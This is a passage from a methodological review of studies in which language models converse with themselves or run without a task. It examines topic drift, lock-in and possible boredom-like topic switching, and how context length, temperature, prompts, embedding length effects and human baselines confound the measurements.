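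The messages in these examples contained little new content. Two copies of Gemini ended by sending each other the single word "Presence", in brackets. Two copies of Qwen exchanged nearly identical short poems that began "Forever in the quiet", followed by "Always" and "Yes". One continued with "Not the silence of nothing left to say" and the other with "Not the hush of forgetting". As in the loop about writing prayer, only a few words changed from one message to the next.

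This is clearly lock-in, but it could also be an exchange of polite farewells that the models had no way to end. The conversations had a fixed length, so the models had to keep replying after they had said goodbye. Lopez-Sola and colleagues noticed that ordinary farewells also produce compressed wording and repetition. They therefore counted a conversation as symbolic compression only if it had stayed in the fourth phase or above for at least four consecutive checks before the final block of identical messages. This rule helps to separate spiritual bliss from ordinary goodbyes, but not from goodbyes that use spiritual language. Giving the models an option to end the conversation would show whether they stay in this state only because they cannot stop.

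The prompt explicitly allowed any topic, so the models could still have changed the subject after saying goodbye. A boredom-like process should make such a switch more likely as the messages become repetitive. But four of the seven models stayed on the same subject, often for more than half of the conversation.

The phases don't describe the other three models' conversations well. In one conversation, two copies of Grok kept writing about an invented lawsuit over a flood. Message after message began, "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch", followed by an expert hearing, a certification order, a dismissal or an appeal. The judge model assigned this conversation to the first phase, initialization, even though it was stuck on one subject. The six phases describe a path towards spiritual bliss, so a conversation that gets stuck on anything else may be mistaken for one at an early stage.

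The flood docket also shows that lock-in and novelty can coexist. The subject and the opening phrase stayed the same, but new hearings and rulings kept appearing. The distance to the nearest earlier message might well have stayed moderate, and under the functional view we would then expect no switch. Long dwell time is evidence against boredom only if the model has stopped producing anything new.

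In one example of drift, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano exchanged greetings, worked on a poem, expanded it into a myth about a "First Weaver", and then discussed how to lay out the text as a PDF. The final messages, about headers and table rows, have almost nothing in common with the myth, but each step followed from the last. Comparing only the myth and the table rows would make the change of subject look abrupt.

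Lopez-Sola and colleagues also embedded the messages and followed them over time. Conversations by the same model usually took similar paths, but those of GPT-4.1 nano and Grok varied more from run to run. Five runs may therefore be enough to estimate the switch rate of a model that always ends in the same way, but not of one that takes a new path each time.

### Agents with no assigned task

Szeider's agents worked differently because they could store notes and make plans. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked on it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature.

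The pattern depended strongly on the model. All six runs by GPT-5 and o3 were projects, and all three by Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophical. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced a mix of experiments and philosophy, while Grok 4 produced one run of each of the three kinds.

Subjects tended to change gradually within a run. One Gemini agent chose to study emergence, the way complex behaviour arises from simple rules. It applied the idea to itself, wrote a description of its own nature, and then asked whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by rereading its self-description. It then decided to predict broader types of action. Each step came from a question raised by the one before, which is closer to curiosity than to boredom.

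The set-up encouraged this continuity, because the note carried over from one cycle to the next often contained a plan. The instructions set no task, but they gave the agent some direction by describing it as "designed for continuous exploration". Chance probably had only a small effect, because Szeider used temperatures of 0.2 or below for all six models.

The agents could also get new material by writing to the operator, who answered. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about eight times per run on average, and o3 less than once. The operator gave the Gemini agent examples of emergence and explained the difference between its hardware and its informational environment, and both shaped its later work. When an agent changes direction after such an answer, the new content comes at least partly from a person.

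In longer runs, researchers could test the effect of the repetition warnings by recording each warning and turning them off in half of the runs. If agents changed the subject equally often without warnings, the warnings would not explain the topic changes.

### Which patterns could each study detect?

The studies are better at detecting drift and lock-in than boredom-like switching or disengagement:

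| Study | Boredom-like switching | Disengagement without switching | Drift | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Only switches that last for many rounds | Partly, from the amount of text | Yes, as distance from the opening | Yes, as fewer topics |
| *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* | Unlikely, with an assigned subject and 20 turns | Partly, from ratings of tone and argument | Yes, as distance from the topic | Yes, as repeated wording |
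| Lopez-Sola and colleagues | No, because the phases don't track subjects | Hard to separate from farewells | Mainly drift towards spiritual bliss | Mainly lock-in to spiritual bliss |
| Szeider | Yes, by reading the logs, if it happens within ten cycles | Partly, from the logs and the amount of text | Yes, by reading the logs | Only if it develops within ten cycles |

Writing less as topics narrow could be a sign of disengagement, but Kong and colleagues' data don't clearly show this. After the researchers removed common words, an average ten-round stretch had 4,022 words early in the run and 3,693 late in the run, an 8% drop that was not statistically significant. The models could still have written about as much but with less content.

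The ten-round stretches are too coarse to show what happened just before a switch. A model could repeat itself for three messages, change the subject and then produce plenty of new material, all within one stretch. The 104,000 individual messages would allow a direct test of whether falling novelty makes a topic more likely to end.

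## Can context length, temperature or the prompt produce the same pattern?

If that test showed that stale topics end sooner, the model might be responding to the staleness, but the software around it can produce the same pattern. In one experiment by Kong and colleagues, a program put old messages back into the context, and a cooldown rule made any message it picked two rounds in a row ineligible for the next two. A subject could therefore drop out of the context because it kept coming up, which would look just like boredom in the transcript.

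### What stays in the context

Long runs usually outgrow the context window, so the program has to drop some of the text. Suppose it keeps only the last ten turns. A model that explained at turn 3 how rings of glass bend light may explain it again at turn 14, because turn 3 is no longer in its context. To someone with the full transcript, this looks like lock-in. Truncation can also cause a topic shift if it removes an opening message that named the subject.

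A simple check is to halve the context window. If the repeats or switches then come about twice as early, truncation is probably causing them. Researchers should also record what was in the context at every turn.

In one of two tests of retrieval memory, Kong and colleagues removed long-term memory entirely from GPT-4-mini. The model's vocabulary grew, but its text stayed closer to its opening, and the cosine distance between separate runs fell by 0.178. Retrieved old messages may therefore help make runs differ.

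In the second test, on four models, the program applied the cooldown rule, removed near-duplicate memories and reserved space for older ones. Distance from the opening didn't change reliably in any model, so repetitive retrieval is unlikely to be the main reason the long runs levelled off.

### Does a long context make the text worse?

A model may also write worse because its context is long. According to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models did worse on longer inputs even when they could find all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction. In an unstructured transcript, such a decline could look like disengagement.

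*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a second effect, called self-conditioning. The researchers varied how many of a model's earlier answers were wrong and measured its accuracy at a fixed later turn. Accuracy fell as errors increased, and larger models were no less prone to this. If dull text has the same effect as wrong answers, one empty reply would make the next more likely, whether or not the subject was stale.

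Both results come from tasks with correct answers. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) studies something closer to an unstructured transcript. It had models generate 128,000 tokens, kept those tokens in context, and measured how well the models could still predict human-written books. This ability stayed nearly constant unless the models also updated their weights on their own text. A long self-written context therefore doesn't have to damage a model's general language ability, though a model that predicts books well can still write repetitively.

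To separate the effect of length from that of repetition, researchers could keep the last few turns and replace all earlier ones with the same number of tokens of text that either covers varied subjects or repeats the current one. If the next turns contain less new material in both cases, length is the likely cause.

### Longer texts look more alike

Text length also distorts the measurements. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and measured the average similarity between comments at each length. Similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 with the embedding model BGE, and from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa. With a third model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

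Embedding distance can greatly overstate the novelty of short replies. If a model's turns shrank from 150 words to 10, the average BGE distance between them might rise from 0.39 to 0.55, even if the model had no new ideas. If its turns grew longer, the distance would fall, which would look like lock-in.

This effect had misled Liu in an earlier study, which concluded that conservative comments on Reddit, unlike liberal ones, became more alike after late 2022 than their previous trend predicted. But the conservative comments had shrunk from 109 words on average in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, from any group or month. This placebo reproduced 81% of the unexpected rise in similarity.

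The same placebo would work for transcripts. Researchers could replace each turn with a random turn of the same length from other transcripts and recalculate the novelty curve. Any trend in the new curve would come from length.

*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reports some evidence against a length effect. Across 4,410 examples, no single dimension of an embedding tracked length strongly enough to change similarity much, although many weak correlations can together have a larger effect. Liu and Shu found that under BGE, longer comments lay closer to the average direction of all comments, with a correlation of 0.60. The effect depends on the embedding model, so researchers need to check the one they use.

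Liu and Shu tested three embedding models, but not OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the one used in the long runs. Kong and colleagues did adjust for message length when they compared their models with Reddit threads, and the gap between the two shrank by 24% or 36%, depending on the form of the adjustment. Their finding that topics narrowed over time doesn't rely on embeddings, and adjusting for length barely changed it. The drop in topic entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.117 before the adjustment and 0.120 after.

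### Why frequent switching can look like standing still

Long passages usually contain more varied content, which also makes their embeddings more similar, apart from the effect of length. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) lengthened sentences by repeating them, by adding the sentences that followed, or by adding random sentences from elsewhere. All three methods brought the embeddings closer together. On scientific abstracts, ten random sentences had about three times the effect of one sentence repeated ten times.

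Gao and colleagues also prove that pooling, which averages many embeddings into one, reduces the distances between texts. The reduction they prove is small, at most 1/*n* of the original distance for *n* texts, or 0.1% for 1,000 texts. Most of the practical effect comes from rescaling the averages to length 1 afterwards.

For transcripts, this has an odd consequence. Take the typical distances between messages in the long runs, 0.412 on the same topic and 0.677 on different topics, and compare two stretches of ten messages by averaging their embeddings:

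| Content of the two stretches | Distance between the averages |
|---|---|
| Both on the same topic | 0.07 |
| Each on its own single topic | 0.49 |
| Twenty messages on twenty topics | 0.17 |

A model that changed the subject with every message would score only about a third as much as one that changed it once.

One prompt Kong and colleagues tried comes close to this case. It restricted the models to history before 1900 and told them to choose a new topic, unrelated to earlier ones, for every message. Distance from the opening didn't change reliably in any of the four models. The models may have ignored the instruction, but even if they had followed it, averages over ten rounds would barely have shown the effect.

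The output limit may have had a similar effect. When Kong and colleagues raised it from 200 tokens per message to 1,500, separate runs became more alike in three of four models, by 0.08 to 0.20. The team split long stretches into chunks of 25,000 characters and averaged the embeddings, so longer messages meant more averaging. But averaging should also have reduced the distances within runs, which didn't change reliably, so it explains at most part of the increase in similarity.

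The best remedy is to embed blocks with equal numbers of tokens, each short enough to stay on one topic. A very low output limit isn't a good substitute, because if most messages hit the limit, you can't tell whether the model would otherwise have started writing less.

### Temperature and accidental switches

Temperature affects how often the subject changes by accident. Suppose that at each step, one token would start a new subject, and its score is 7 below that of the most likely token. At temperature 1, the model would pick it about once per 1,000 tokens. At temperature 2, it would do so about 29 times per 1,000 tokens, and at 0.5, less than once per million. Switch rates from runs at different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

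Kong and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in 200-round conversations. Two models gave striking results:

| | Phi-4 at 0 | Phi-4 at 2 | GPT-4-mini at 0 | GPT-4-mini at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, relative to temperature 0 | 1 | about 36 | 1 | about 21 |
| Distance from the run's own opening | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Distance between separate runs | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

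Phi-4 used 36 times as many different words, while the measured meaning of its text hardly changed. But by round 2 it was writing gibberish such as "hypothetical elic operatives Celest models elect pang identifier". So either the models collapsed onto a narrow range of meanings, or the embedding model places all such gibberish close together.

The distances between runs favour the second explanation. At temperature 0, Phi-4's runs were three times as far from each other as from their own openings. At temperature 2, both distances were 0.02. Separate runs share no history, so if each had settled on a subject, they would be this close only if they had settled on the same one. We would expect such small distances if every stretch were a large random sample from the same vocabulary, because the differences between samples average out.

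The other two models fit this explanation too. At temperature 2, DeepSeek-V3's text was strange but still partly readable, with phrases such as "voice a helix of quiet static". The text's distance from the opening was within 0.01 of its value at the standard temperature of 0.9. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no reliable change either.

*Signal in Noise* (Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues, 2022) offers some independent support. It reports a direction in the embeddings of CharacterBERT, a model that reads words letter by letter, that separates random strings of letters from real words. Gibberish can therefore have something in common in an embedding space, although CharacterBERT is a different model and the test used short strings.

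Embeddings seem to place well-mixed gibberish together but keep repetitive gibberish distinct. In the diversity training by Kong and colleagues, repeated nonsense pushed separate runs apart by 0.26, and one run kept repeating variants of "next".

Kong and colleagues suggest that moderate temperatures leave room for variation without destroying coherence. They don't conclude that higher temperatures generally reduce diversity. One test would be to shuffle the words of the temperature-2 transcripts across all stretches and runs, then embed them again. If the distances barely changed, the original text had no topics detectable in the embeddings.

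Temperature 0 removes the randomness from token choice, but Phi-4's runs still ended up far apart. The agents had different randomly assigned names in each run and spoke in random order. Names are part of the prompt, so researchers should use the same names in all the conditions they compare.

### Prompts that ask for the result

A prompt can produce topic switching that looks like boredom by asking for it directly. One of the prompts from Kong and colleagues includes the line "MEMORY is a blacklist, not a seed" and tells the model to start again in a different direction if it detects repetition. A switch under this prompt would show only that the model follows instructions. Szeider's description of the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" is a milder case of the same problem.

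Here is how five of the prompts changed the distance from the opening, compared with the standard prompt:

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid everything in memory | +0.019 | +0.089 | +0.050 | +0.058 |
| A shared workspace with whiteboards | +0.081 | +0.027 | −0.012 | +0.044 |
| A new historical topic every time | +0.056 | −0.001 | −0.039 | −0.010 |
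| Three abstract personalities | −0.019 | −0.018 | −0.014 | −0.086 |
| Brainstorming roles | −0.024 | −0.040 | −0.106 | −0.112 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the two largest decreases in the table are statistically significant. Both came from a prompt meant to keep the discussion diverse. It made one agent the explorer, one the critic, and one the "Branch Keeper", to prevent early agreement. The prompt also turned an open-ended conversation into a research meeting, which may be why the text moved less. A sixth prompt, which gave the agents biographies of well-known scholars, significantly reduced movement in GPT-5.6 Luna.

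The instruction in the first row may well have worked a little, although the changes weren't statistically significant. All four are positive, and GPT-4-mini's distance rose by 0.089 from only about 0.12. With three runs per condition, even that increase of about 75% couldn't be distinguished from chance.

Wording also seemed to matter in other studies. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) covers loops in which a model repeatedly transforms its own output. Depending on the prompt, the text either converged on a small region or kept moving into new regions. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, most but not all opening sentences led to a loop, some early and others only in the last few turns. We can therefore learn little about a model by testing it with a single opening sentence.

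Repeating an instruction can also limit how far the text drifts. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from their original goal levelled off during multi-turn tasks, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Many programs, including the one behind the long runs, send the model its standing instructions at every step, which might act as a constant reminder and contribute to the levelling off. Comparing runs that send the instructions at every step with runs that send them only once would test this.

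Even a question asked after the conversation can shape the result. The blog post *Mapping LLM attractor states* gave DeepSeek V3 1,000 long conversations and followed each with the prompt "Deeply feel into which part of you which is most alive right now". The answers formed five clusters, which the post tentatively interpreted as states of the model. A commenter objected that the question itself might be creating the clusters, and suggested repeating the test with something like "Describe your current processing state." If the clusters disappeared, that would mean they depended more on the question than on the model.

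### Who the model is talking to

Chat models are designed for turns between a user and an assistant. When two models talk, the program usually labels the other model's messages as the user's, so each model may respond as if its partner were a person who wants help. The labels can also narrow the content. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that structured chat templates significantly reduced the range of topics and meanings in chat models' output, compared with simpler prompts.

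It also matters whether a model has been told that its partner is a model. This is unclear in one published set of self-talk transcripts. The write-up gives the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation) as "You are a helpful assistant", but a reader noticed that two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote almost from the start as if they were both AI. The code also contained a disabled system prompt, and the reader asked whether the transcripts had come from that one. If a prompt had told the models what they were, their long discussions of self-awareness would partly reflect the experimenter's choice of subject.

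A model's conversation partner can change the measurements. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Claude's consecutive turns were less similar in meaning when it talked to a different model than when it talked to a copy of itself. Kong and colleagues found that separate runs of Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna were more alike when the model wrote alone than when it was in a group of three. DeepSeek-V3's runs seemed less alike when it wrote alone, but that difference wasn't quite significant. Results from a model writing alone may therefore not apply to the same model in conversation.

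### Training that imitates interest

Developers train chat models to be helpful, and helpful replies can look interested. A model may call every idea fascinating and end each message by asking what to explore next, even if it has added nothing for ten turns. Enthusiasm and questions are therefore weak evidence that a model is still engaged. The closing questions can also look like attempts to change the subject.

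Kong and colleagues tested one part of this training, the tendency to agree with the user. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3 8B to weaken its preference for agreeable answers, which fell from 1.53 to 0.63 on their scale. The distances within and between runs hardly changed, so agreeableness is probably not what limited this model's range. The adjustment was crude, though. When asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the adjusted model started its answer with "No" and then called the statement a fact.

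The rest of the helpfulness training was still in place. A better test would compare a base model with the chat model made from it, giving both the same opening sentence as plain text. If only the chat model keeps sounding interested when its content runs out, the tone probably comes from the later training.

### Varying several settings at once

Changing one setting at a time can't show whether settings interact. A high temperature might break loops in a short context but not in a long one, for example. A factorial design tests every combination. With four settings and two levels each, there are 16:

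| Setting | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Last 4,000 tokens | Last 32,000 tokens |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Prompt | A neutral opening sentence | The same sentence plus an invitation to explore |
| Partner | No information about the partner | A statement that the partner is an AI |

Everything else should stay the same, including the output limit and the agents' names. The agents should have no retrieval memory and receive no warnings about repetition. Each combination should use the same several opening sentences.

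The switch rate will probably differ between the 16 combinations of the four settings, but that wouldn't be evidence against boredom. The test is whether stale topics are more likely to end than fresh ones of the same age. If this happens only when the prompt includes an invitation to explore, the prompt is the likely explanation. If it happens in most combinations, the four settings are unlikely to be the cause.

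### How many runs are enough?

Kong and colleagues' data are useful for planning such an experiment. They ran six 200-round conversations for each of five models and estimated the uncertainty in the distance between runs with a jackknife, which recalculates the distance leaving out one run at a time. The last column below shows roughly the smallest difference between two conditions that would have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level, calculated as 2.8 × √2 times the standard error.

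| Runs per condition | Average standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.033 | 0.13 |

With three runs per condition, a difference between conditions would be detectable only if it were about as large as the full range of GPT-4-mini's runs at temperature 0. The standard error with three runs was 0.036 for Claude Sonnet 5 but 0.108 for Phi-4.

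Six runs per condition are still too few to detect small effects. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 41 runs per condition. The factorial design needs fewer runs because each one provides information about all four settings. With 96 runs, six in each of the 16 combinations, it could detect a difference of about 0.05 for each setting. Testing the settings one at a time against a shared baseline would take about 240 runs for the same precision. Interactions between two settings would have to be about twice as large to be detectable.

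These figures apply to the distance between runs within a single ten-round stretch. For the switching hazard, the number of switches matters more. If half of all turns are stale and staleness doubles the hazard, an 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 65 switches, or more if switches in the same run influence each other. At one switch every 20 turns, six runs of about 220 turns would be enough for one combination of settings. A model that settles on one topic early might never produce that many switches.

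## How do model transcripts compare with human ones?

Even a precise switch rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, since one switch every 20 turns could be high or low. Human text can provide that baseline, and people can also say whether they were bored. But most human text comes from situations quite unlike a model talking to itself.

### Which human text is a fair comparison?

Researchers have measured at least four kinds of human text in similar ways. They differ from a closed model transcript in several respects:

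| Text | Time pressure | Speakers | Outside input | Access to earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model transcript | None | One model or a few | None | Whatever is still in the context |
| Reddit thread | None | Often dozens | News, links and each commenter's own life | The whole thread |
| Video call between strangers | Quick replies | Two | The other person's life and surroundings | From memory |
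| List of animals | Three minutes | One | Almost none | Mostly from memory |
| Thinking aloud alone | Ten minutes to fill | One | The room | From memory |

A person thinking aloud is most like a single model continuing its own text, and a video call is most like two copies of a model talking. A Reddit thread is written, like a model transcript, and its earlier messages stay readable. But its main differences from a closed loop are that it has more speakers and receives outside input, the two things most likely to bring in new subjects.

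No human text is completely closed to outside material, because even a person alone in a room draws on a lifetime of memories. A model arguably draws on its training in a similar way. The fairest comparison would probably be with two or three people typing to each other for hours, with no set topic, no internet and the whole chat on screen.

### Many authors against a closed loop

Kong and colleagues chose six questions at random from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit and gave each one to groups of three copies of the same model. They used four models and kept 20,000 tokens of each discussion, so the human and model texts had the same topic and length.

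| | Reddit | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the first 200 tokens | 0.507 | 0.367 | 0.140 |
| Normalised Vendi Score | 0.562 | 0.249 | 0.313 |

Each Vendi Score covers a set of twenty 100-token chunks, so the human score is equivalent to about 11 distinct chunks out of 20, and the models' score to about 5. The human thread also moved further from its opening than the model transcripts did on all six questions.

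The four models' average distances ranged from 0.282 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.434 for DeepSeek-V3. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 was closer to the Reddit threads than to GPT-5.6 Luna.

Most of the gap in the Vendi Score was there from the start. Between the first 6,000 tokens and the last 6,000, the score rose by 0.025 (half a chunk) in the human threads and fell by 0.015 (a third of a chunk) in the model discussions, while the overall gap is about six chunks. If the model discussions had started out as varied as the human threads and become less varied later, the gap should have been small at first.

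A second comparison, of single messages, gives a similar result. Kong and colleagues measured how far each comment in 2,000 Reddit threads was from the first comment, and did the same for model messages in conversations without a topic. The second Reddit comment was at a distance of 0.690, compared with 0.283 for the second model message. At the 92nd message, the distances were 0.748 and 0.458, so the gap had shrunk from 0.407 to 0.290. However, the Reddit distances had less room to increase, because the first two comments were already about as far apart as model messages on different topics.

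Thread structure probably explains much of that early distance. The researchers ordered the comments by time, so the second comment may be another person's separate answer to the original post and not a reply to the first. The distance between two such comments can be large even though nobody has changed the subject.

A bored commenter can also stop writing, and someone else will write the next comment. If everyone loses interest, the thread ends. Only 1,008 of the 2,000 threads were long enough to include in the comparison at the 92nd message, whereas the models had to keep writing. A Reddit thread therefore can't show how one writer behaves after a subject stops being interesting.

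Kong and colleagues tried to adjust for the number of contributors, which reduced the distance gap from 0.140 to 0.126 and the Vendi gap from 0.313 to 0.225. But the model groups never had more than three contributors, so the adjustment extrapolates a trend from much larger human groups. The adjusted Vendi gap is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.134 to 0.465.

Adding more speakers doesn't seem to help the models much. In the conversations without a topic, five copies used a larger vocabulary than three but didn't consistently cover a wider range of meaning. Mixing three different models didn't reliably widen the range either, nor did inserting random noise every 30 rounds. Kong and colleagues point out that people bring disagreement, different experiences and new observations of the world to a discussion. On that view, adding copies of one model helps little because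 they mostly don't have different things to say.

Human text on the same question scored much higher at the same length, so the low model scores aren't due to a limit of the measures. But the comparison doesn't show that being a closed loop caused the difference. One way to test that would be to have many copies of a model answer a question without seeing each other's answers, then join the answers into an artificial thread. If the thread's scores came close to Reddit's, the thread format would explain much of the gap, but if they stayed low, the models' narrow range would be the better explanation.

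### Can temperature make up the difference?

In the verbal fluency task, a standard test of memory search, one person names as many members of a category as they can in a fixed time, so the list avoids the problem of many authors. People tend to name animals in clusters, such as pets, and then switch to another cluster. According to one theory, they switch when they stop finding new names in a cluster, much as a foraging animal leaves a patch when little food is left. If so, switching clusters is a small-scale version of leaving a stale subject.

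*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) analysed lists of animals from 82 people and from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The people had three minutes. The models had no time limit, but the researchers drew the lengths of the models' lists from the lengths of the human ones. To make the models' lists more varied, the researchers told the models to answer as someone in one of 30 occupations. They repeated this at eight temperatures from 0 to 1.

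They used three measures. Step size is the cosine distance between the list's embeddings before and after the next animal is added. Step-size entropy is meant to measure how unpredictable the steps are. Spread is the average distance of the animals from the centre of the list.

People scored higher than every model on all three measures, at every temperature. The researchers had expected models to take larger and less predictable steps than people, because earlier studies had found that models' word associations were more scattered.

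The comparison at separate temperatures was less clear. This table shows where Paris-Colombo and colleagues report no reliable difference from people, or the closest agreement with them:

| Model | Step-size entropy | Step size | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0, 0.60, 1.0 | 0, 0.15, 0.60, 0.75, 1.0 | About 0.30 to 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0, 0.60, 1.0 | 0, 0.45, 0.60, 1.0 | None |

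The researchers conclude that no temperature reproduced the whole human profile. The results for Claude and GPT-4o fit this conclusion, but Gemini at a temperature of 0.60 seems to match people on all three measures.

That match may not mean much, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two groups are the same. The pattern is also erratic, since GPT-4o's step sizes were similar to people's at temperatures of 0 and 0.45 but not at 0.15 or 0.30. If temperature controlled how widely a model searches, we would expect a smoother trend. With only 30 lists per setting, some of these matches and mismatches are probably chance. The most convincing result is GPT-4o's spread, which was below the human level at every temperature.

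The entropy result is hard to interpret. The researchers split the steps in each list at the list's median. About half the steps fall on each side in almost any list, so the entropy should be close to 1 bit for both people and models. It also doesn't depend on the order of the steps. The researchers then adjusted the entropy for the number of steps, and the difference between people and models may come from that adjustment.

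A smaller problem is that step size probably shrinks as a list grows, because adding one animal changes a long list less than a short one. Matching the list lengths should remove most of this effect.

Even a perfect match between the model and human transcripts would be little evidence about boredom, because both the people and the models were told to name many different animals. Switching from pets to another cluster helps with that task, whether or not pets have become dull. The people also had to remember what they had already named, while the models had their whole list in context.

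### Do bored people change the subject differently?

Two studies of human speech compare measures of topic change with how people felt. In one, Fischer and Ram analyzed 1,655 video calls between strangers, who talked for at least 25 minutes with no guidance on what to discuss and rated their mood on a nine-point scale before and after. The average rating rose from 6.1 to 7.3, and the rise was 0.43 points larger for each additional bit of topic entropy. Pairs who differed more in openness, a personality trait, had slightly higher topic entropy.

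However, the entropy values don't fit the method. The maximum for nine topic clusters is 3.2 bits, but Fischer and Ram report an average of 7.88 and a minimum of 6.47. An entropy of 7.88 bits would require at least 235 topics. A typical call has a few hundred turns, so the software may have treated every turn as a separate category. In that case, the score would mainly reflect the number of turns, and the result would mean that people's mood improved more in calls with more turns.

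These values would need recalculating before they could serve as a human reference for topic entropy. Even then, the link with mood could run in either direction, because people enjoying a conversation may be more willing to try new subjects. Mood is also a much broader measure than boredom.

Raffaelli, Malusa and colleagues (2023), in *Creative Minds at Rest*, asked about boredom directly. They had 81 adults speak their thoughts aloud for ten minutes with no task, much as in the think-aloud study that counted abrupt and associational transitions. They also gave them a test of divergent thinking, which scores how original their ideas are.

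People with higher originality scores reported less boredom during the ten minutes. They also spoke more words, and more of their transitions were loosely associative instead of sharp. According to the University of Arizona's *Creative people enjoy idle time more than others*, they often marked these links with phrases like "speaking of which", while many other participants tended to jump between seemingly unrelated thoughts.

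In a second study, of 2,612 people, those who considered themselves more creative reported less boredom during the COVID-19 pandemic. It relied on self-ratings and didn't measure how people moved from one thought to the next.

These links could be quite weak. An ordinary correlation becomes statistically significant at about 0.22 with 81 people, which corresponds to 5% of the variation between people, and at 0.04 with 2,612 people.

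The direction of the results fits the idea that boredom makes people leave a subject without leading them to a related one. But the evidence is indirect, because it links boredom to associative transitions only through originality. If originality had a correlation of −0.3 with boredom and 0.3 with associative transitions, the correlation between boredom and associative transitions could be anywhere from −1 to 0.82, so more bored people might make more associative transitions.

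A direct correlation would still not establish the cause. People who easily find connections may have less reason to jump to an unrelated subject and may also enjoy their thoughts more. A rating for the whole ten minutes also can't show whether boredom rose before a sharp transition.

The link between boredom and mind-wandering may also differ from person to person. *The association between boredom and mind-wandering weakens with increasing depressive symptom severity* reports that boredom and excessive mind-wandering were less closely linked in people with more severe depressive symptoms. An average across all people could hide such differences.

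If the pattern in Raffaelli and colleagues' study holds, a model transcript with many, mostly associative topic changes would resemble the speech of the more original and less bored participants.

### What a human baseline can calibrate

Human transcripts are most useful for checking the measuring tools. Researchers can run the same boundary detector and embedding model on human conversations in which annotators have marked the topics. This shows how many real switches the detector misses and how much the embedding distance usually jumps at a switch. Cutoffs based on these results still need to be checked on model text.

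Human and model transcripts also need to be measured in the same units. The researchers who collected the video calls divided them into turns in three ways. One method starts a new turn whenever anybody speaks, even to say "Yeah". Another continues the turn until the speaker finishes a sentence. In an example that Fischer and Ram reproduce, the first method produces ten turns and the second produces four. At that ratio, a topic that lasts 20 turns by the first method would last eight by the second. Models rarely interrupt each other with "Yeah", so dwell times in words or tokens are easier to compare.

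People who think aloud can also rate their boredom, and model transcripts contain no such ratings. If novelty doesn't fall as people become more bored, there is little reason to treat falling novelty as a sign of boredom in a model. If it does fall, the measure is more credible, but only as a measure of how people behave when they are bored.

Matching the human numbers wouldn't show that a model changes the subject for the same reasons people do. If a program rolled a 20-sided die after every turn and changed the subject whenever it landed on 1, regardless of whether the subject was stale, its topics would last 20 turns on average. That is about as long as topics lasted in the video calls when annotators divided them coarsely. Research on word lists has the same problem. Paris-Colombo and colleagues cite a 2015 paper titled *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging*,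 so even the human pattern of clusters and switches may not require anyone to notice that a cluster has run out.

A language model could change the subject about as often as people do without responding to whether the current one has gone stale, because it learns from text that people wrote. Some of those people changed the subject because they were bored. The model could learn how often a phrase like "anyway" introduces a new subject and reproduce that rate.

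A mismatch with human transcripts wouldn't rule out a boredom analogue either. A model that left every subject after 200 stale turns would switch far less often than people do, but staleness would still cause its switches.

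## How can disengagement be told apart from drift?

To show that staleness makes a model switch topics or write less, researchers have to rule out processes that produce the same pattern regardless of staleness. They can simulate such processes, compare stale topics with fresh ones of the same age, and edit the transcript to see how the model continues.

### What can happen without any staleness?

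A null model is a simple process that lacks the effect of interest, so it shows how a measure behaves without that effect. One example is an invented language model whose turns always stay around the same region of meaning. Each turn's embedding is *e*ₜ = *m* + *x*ₜ, where *m* is the average embedding and *x*ₜ is that turn's deviation from it. Neighbouring turns tend to deviate in similar directions, and the correlation between deviations *k* turns apart is *r*ᵏ. The process is stationary, which means that its statistics never change, so the language model is not narrowing its range or running out of material.

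Every embedding has length 1, so the average squared length of the deviations is 1 − |*m*|². The cosine between two embeddings is their dot product, and the terms that combine *m* with a deviation average out to zero. This leaves an expected cosine of |*m*|² + (1 − |*m*|²)*r*ᵏ between the first turn and the turn *k* steps later. The expected distance from the start is one minus that:

(1 − |*m*|²)(1 − *r*ᵏ).

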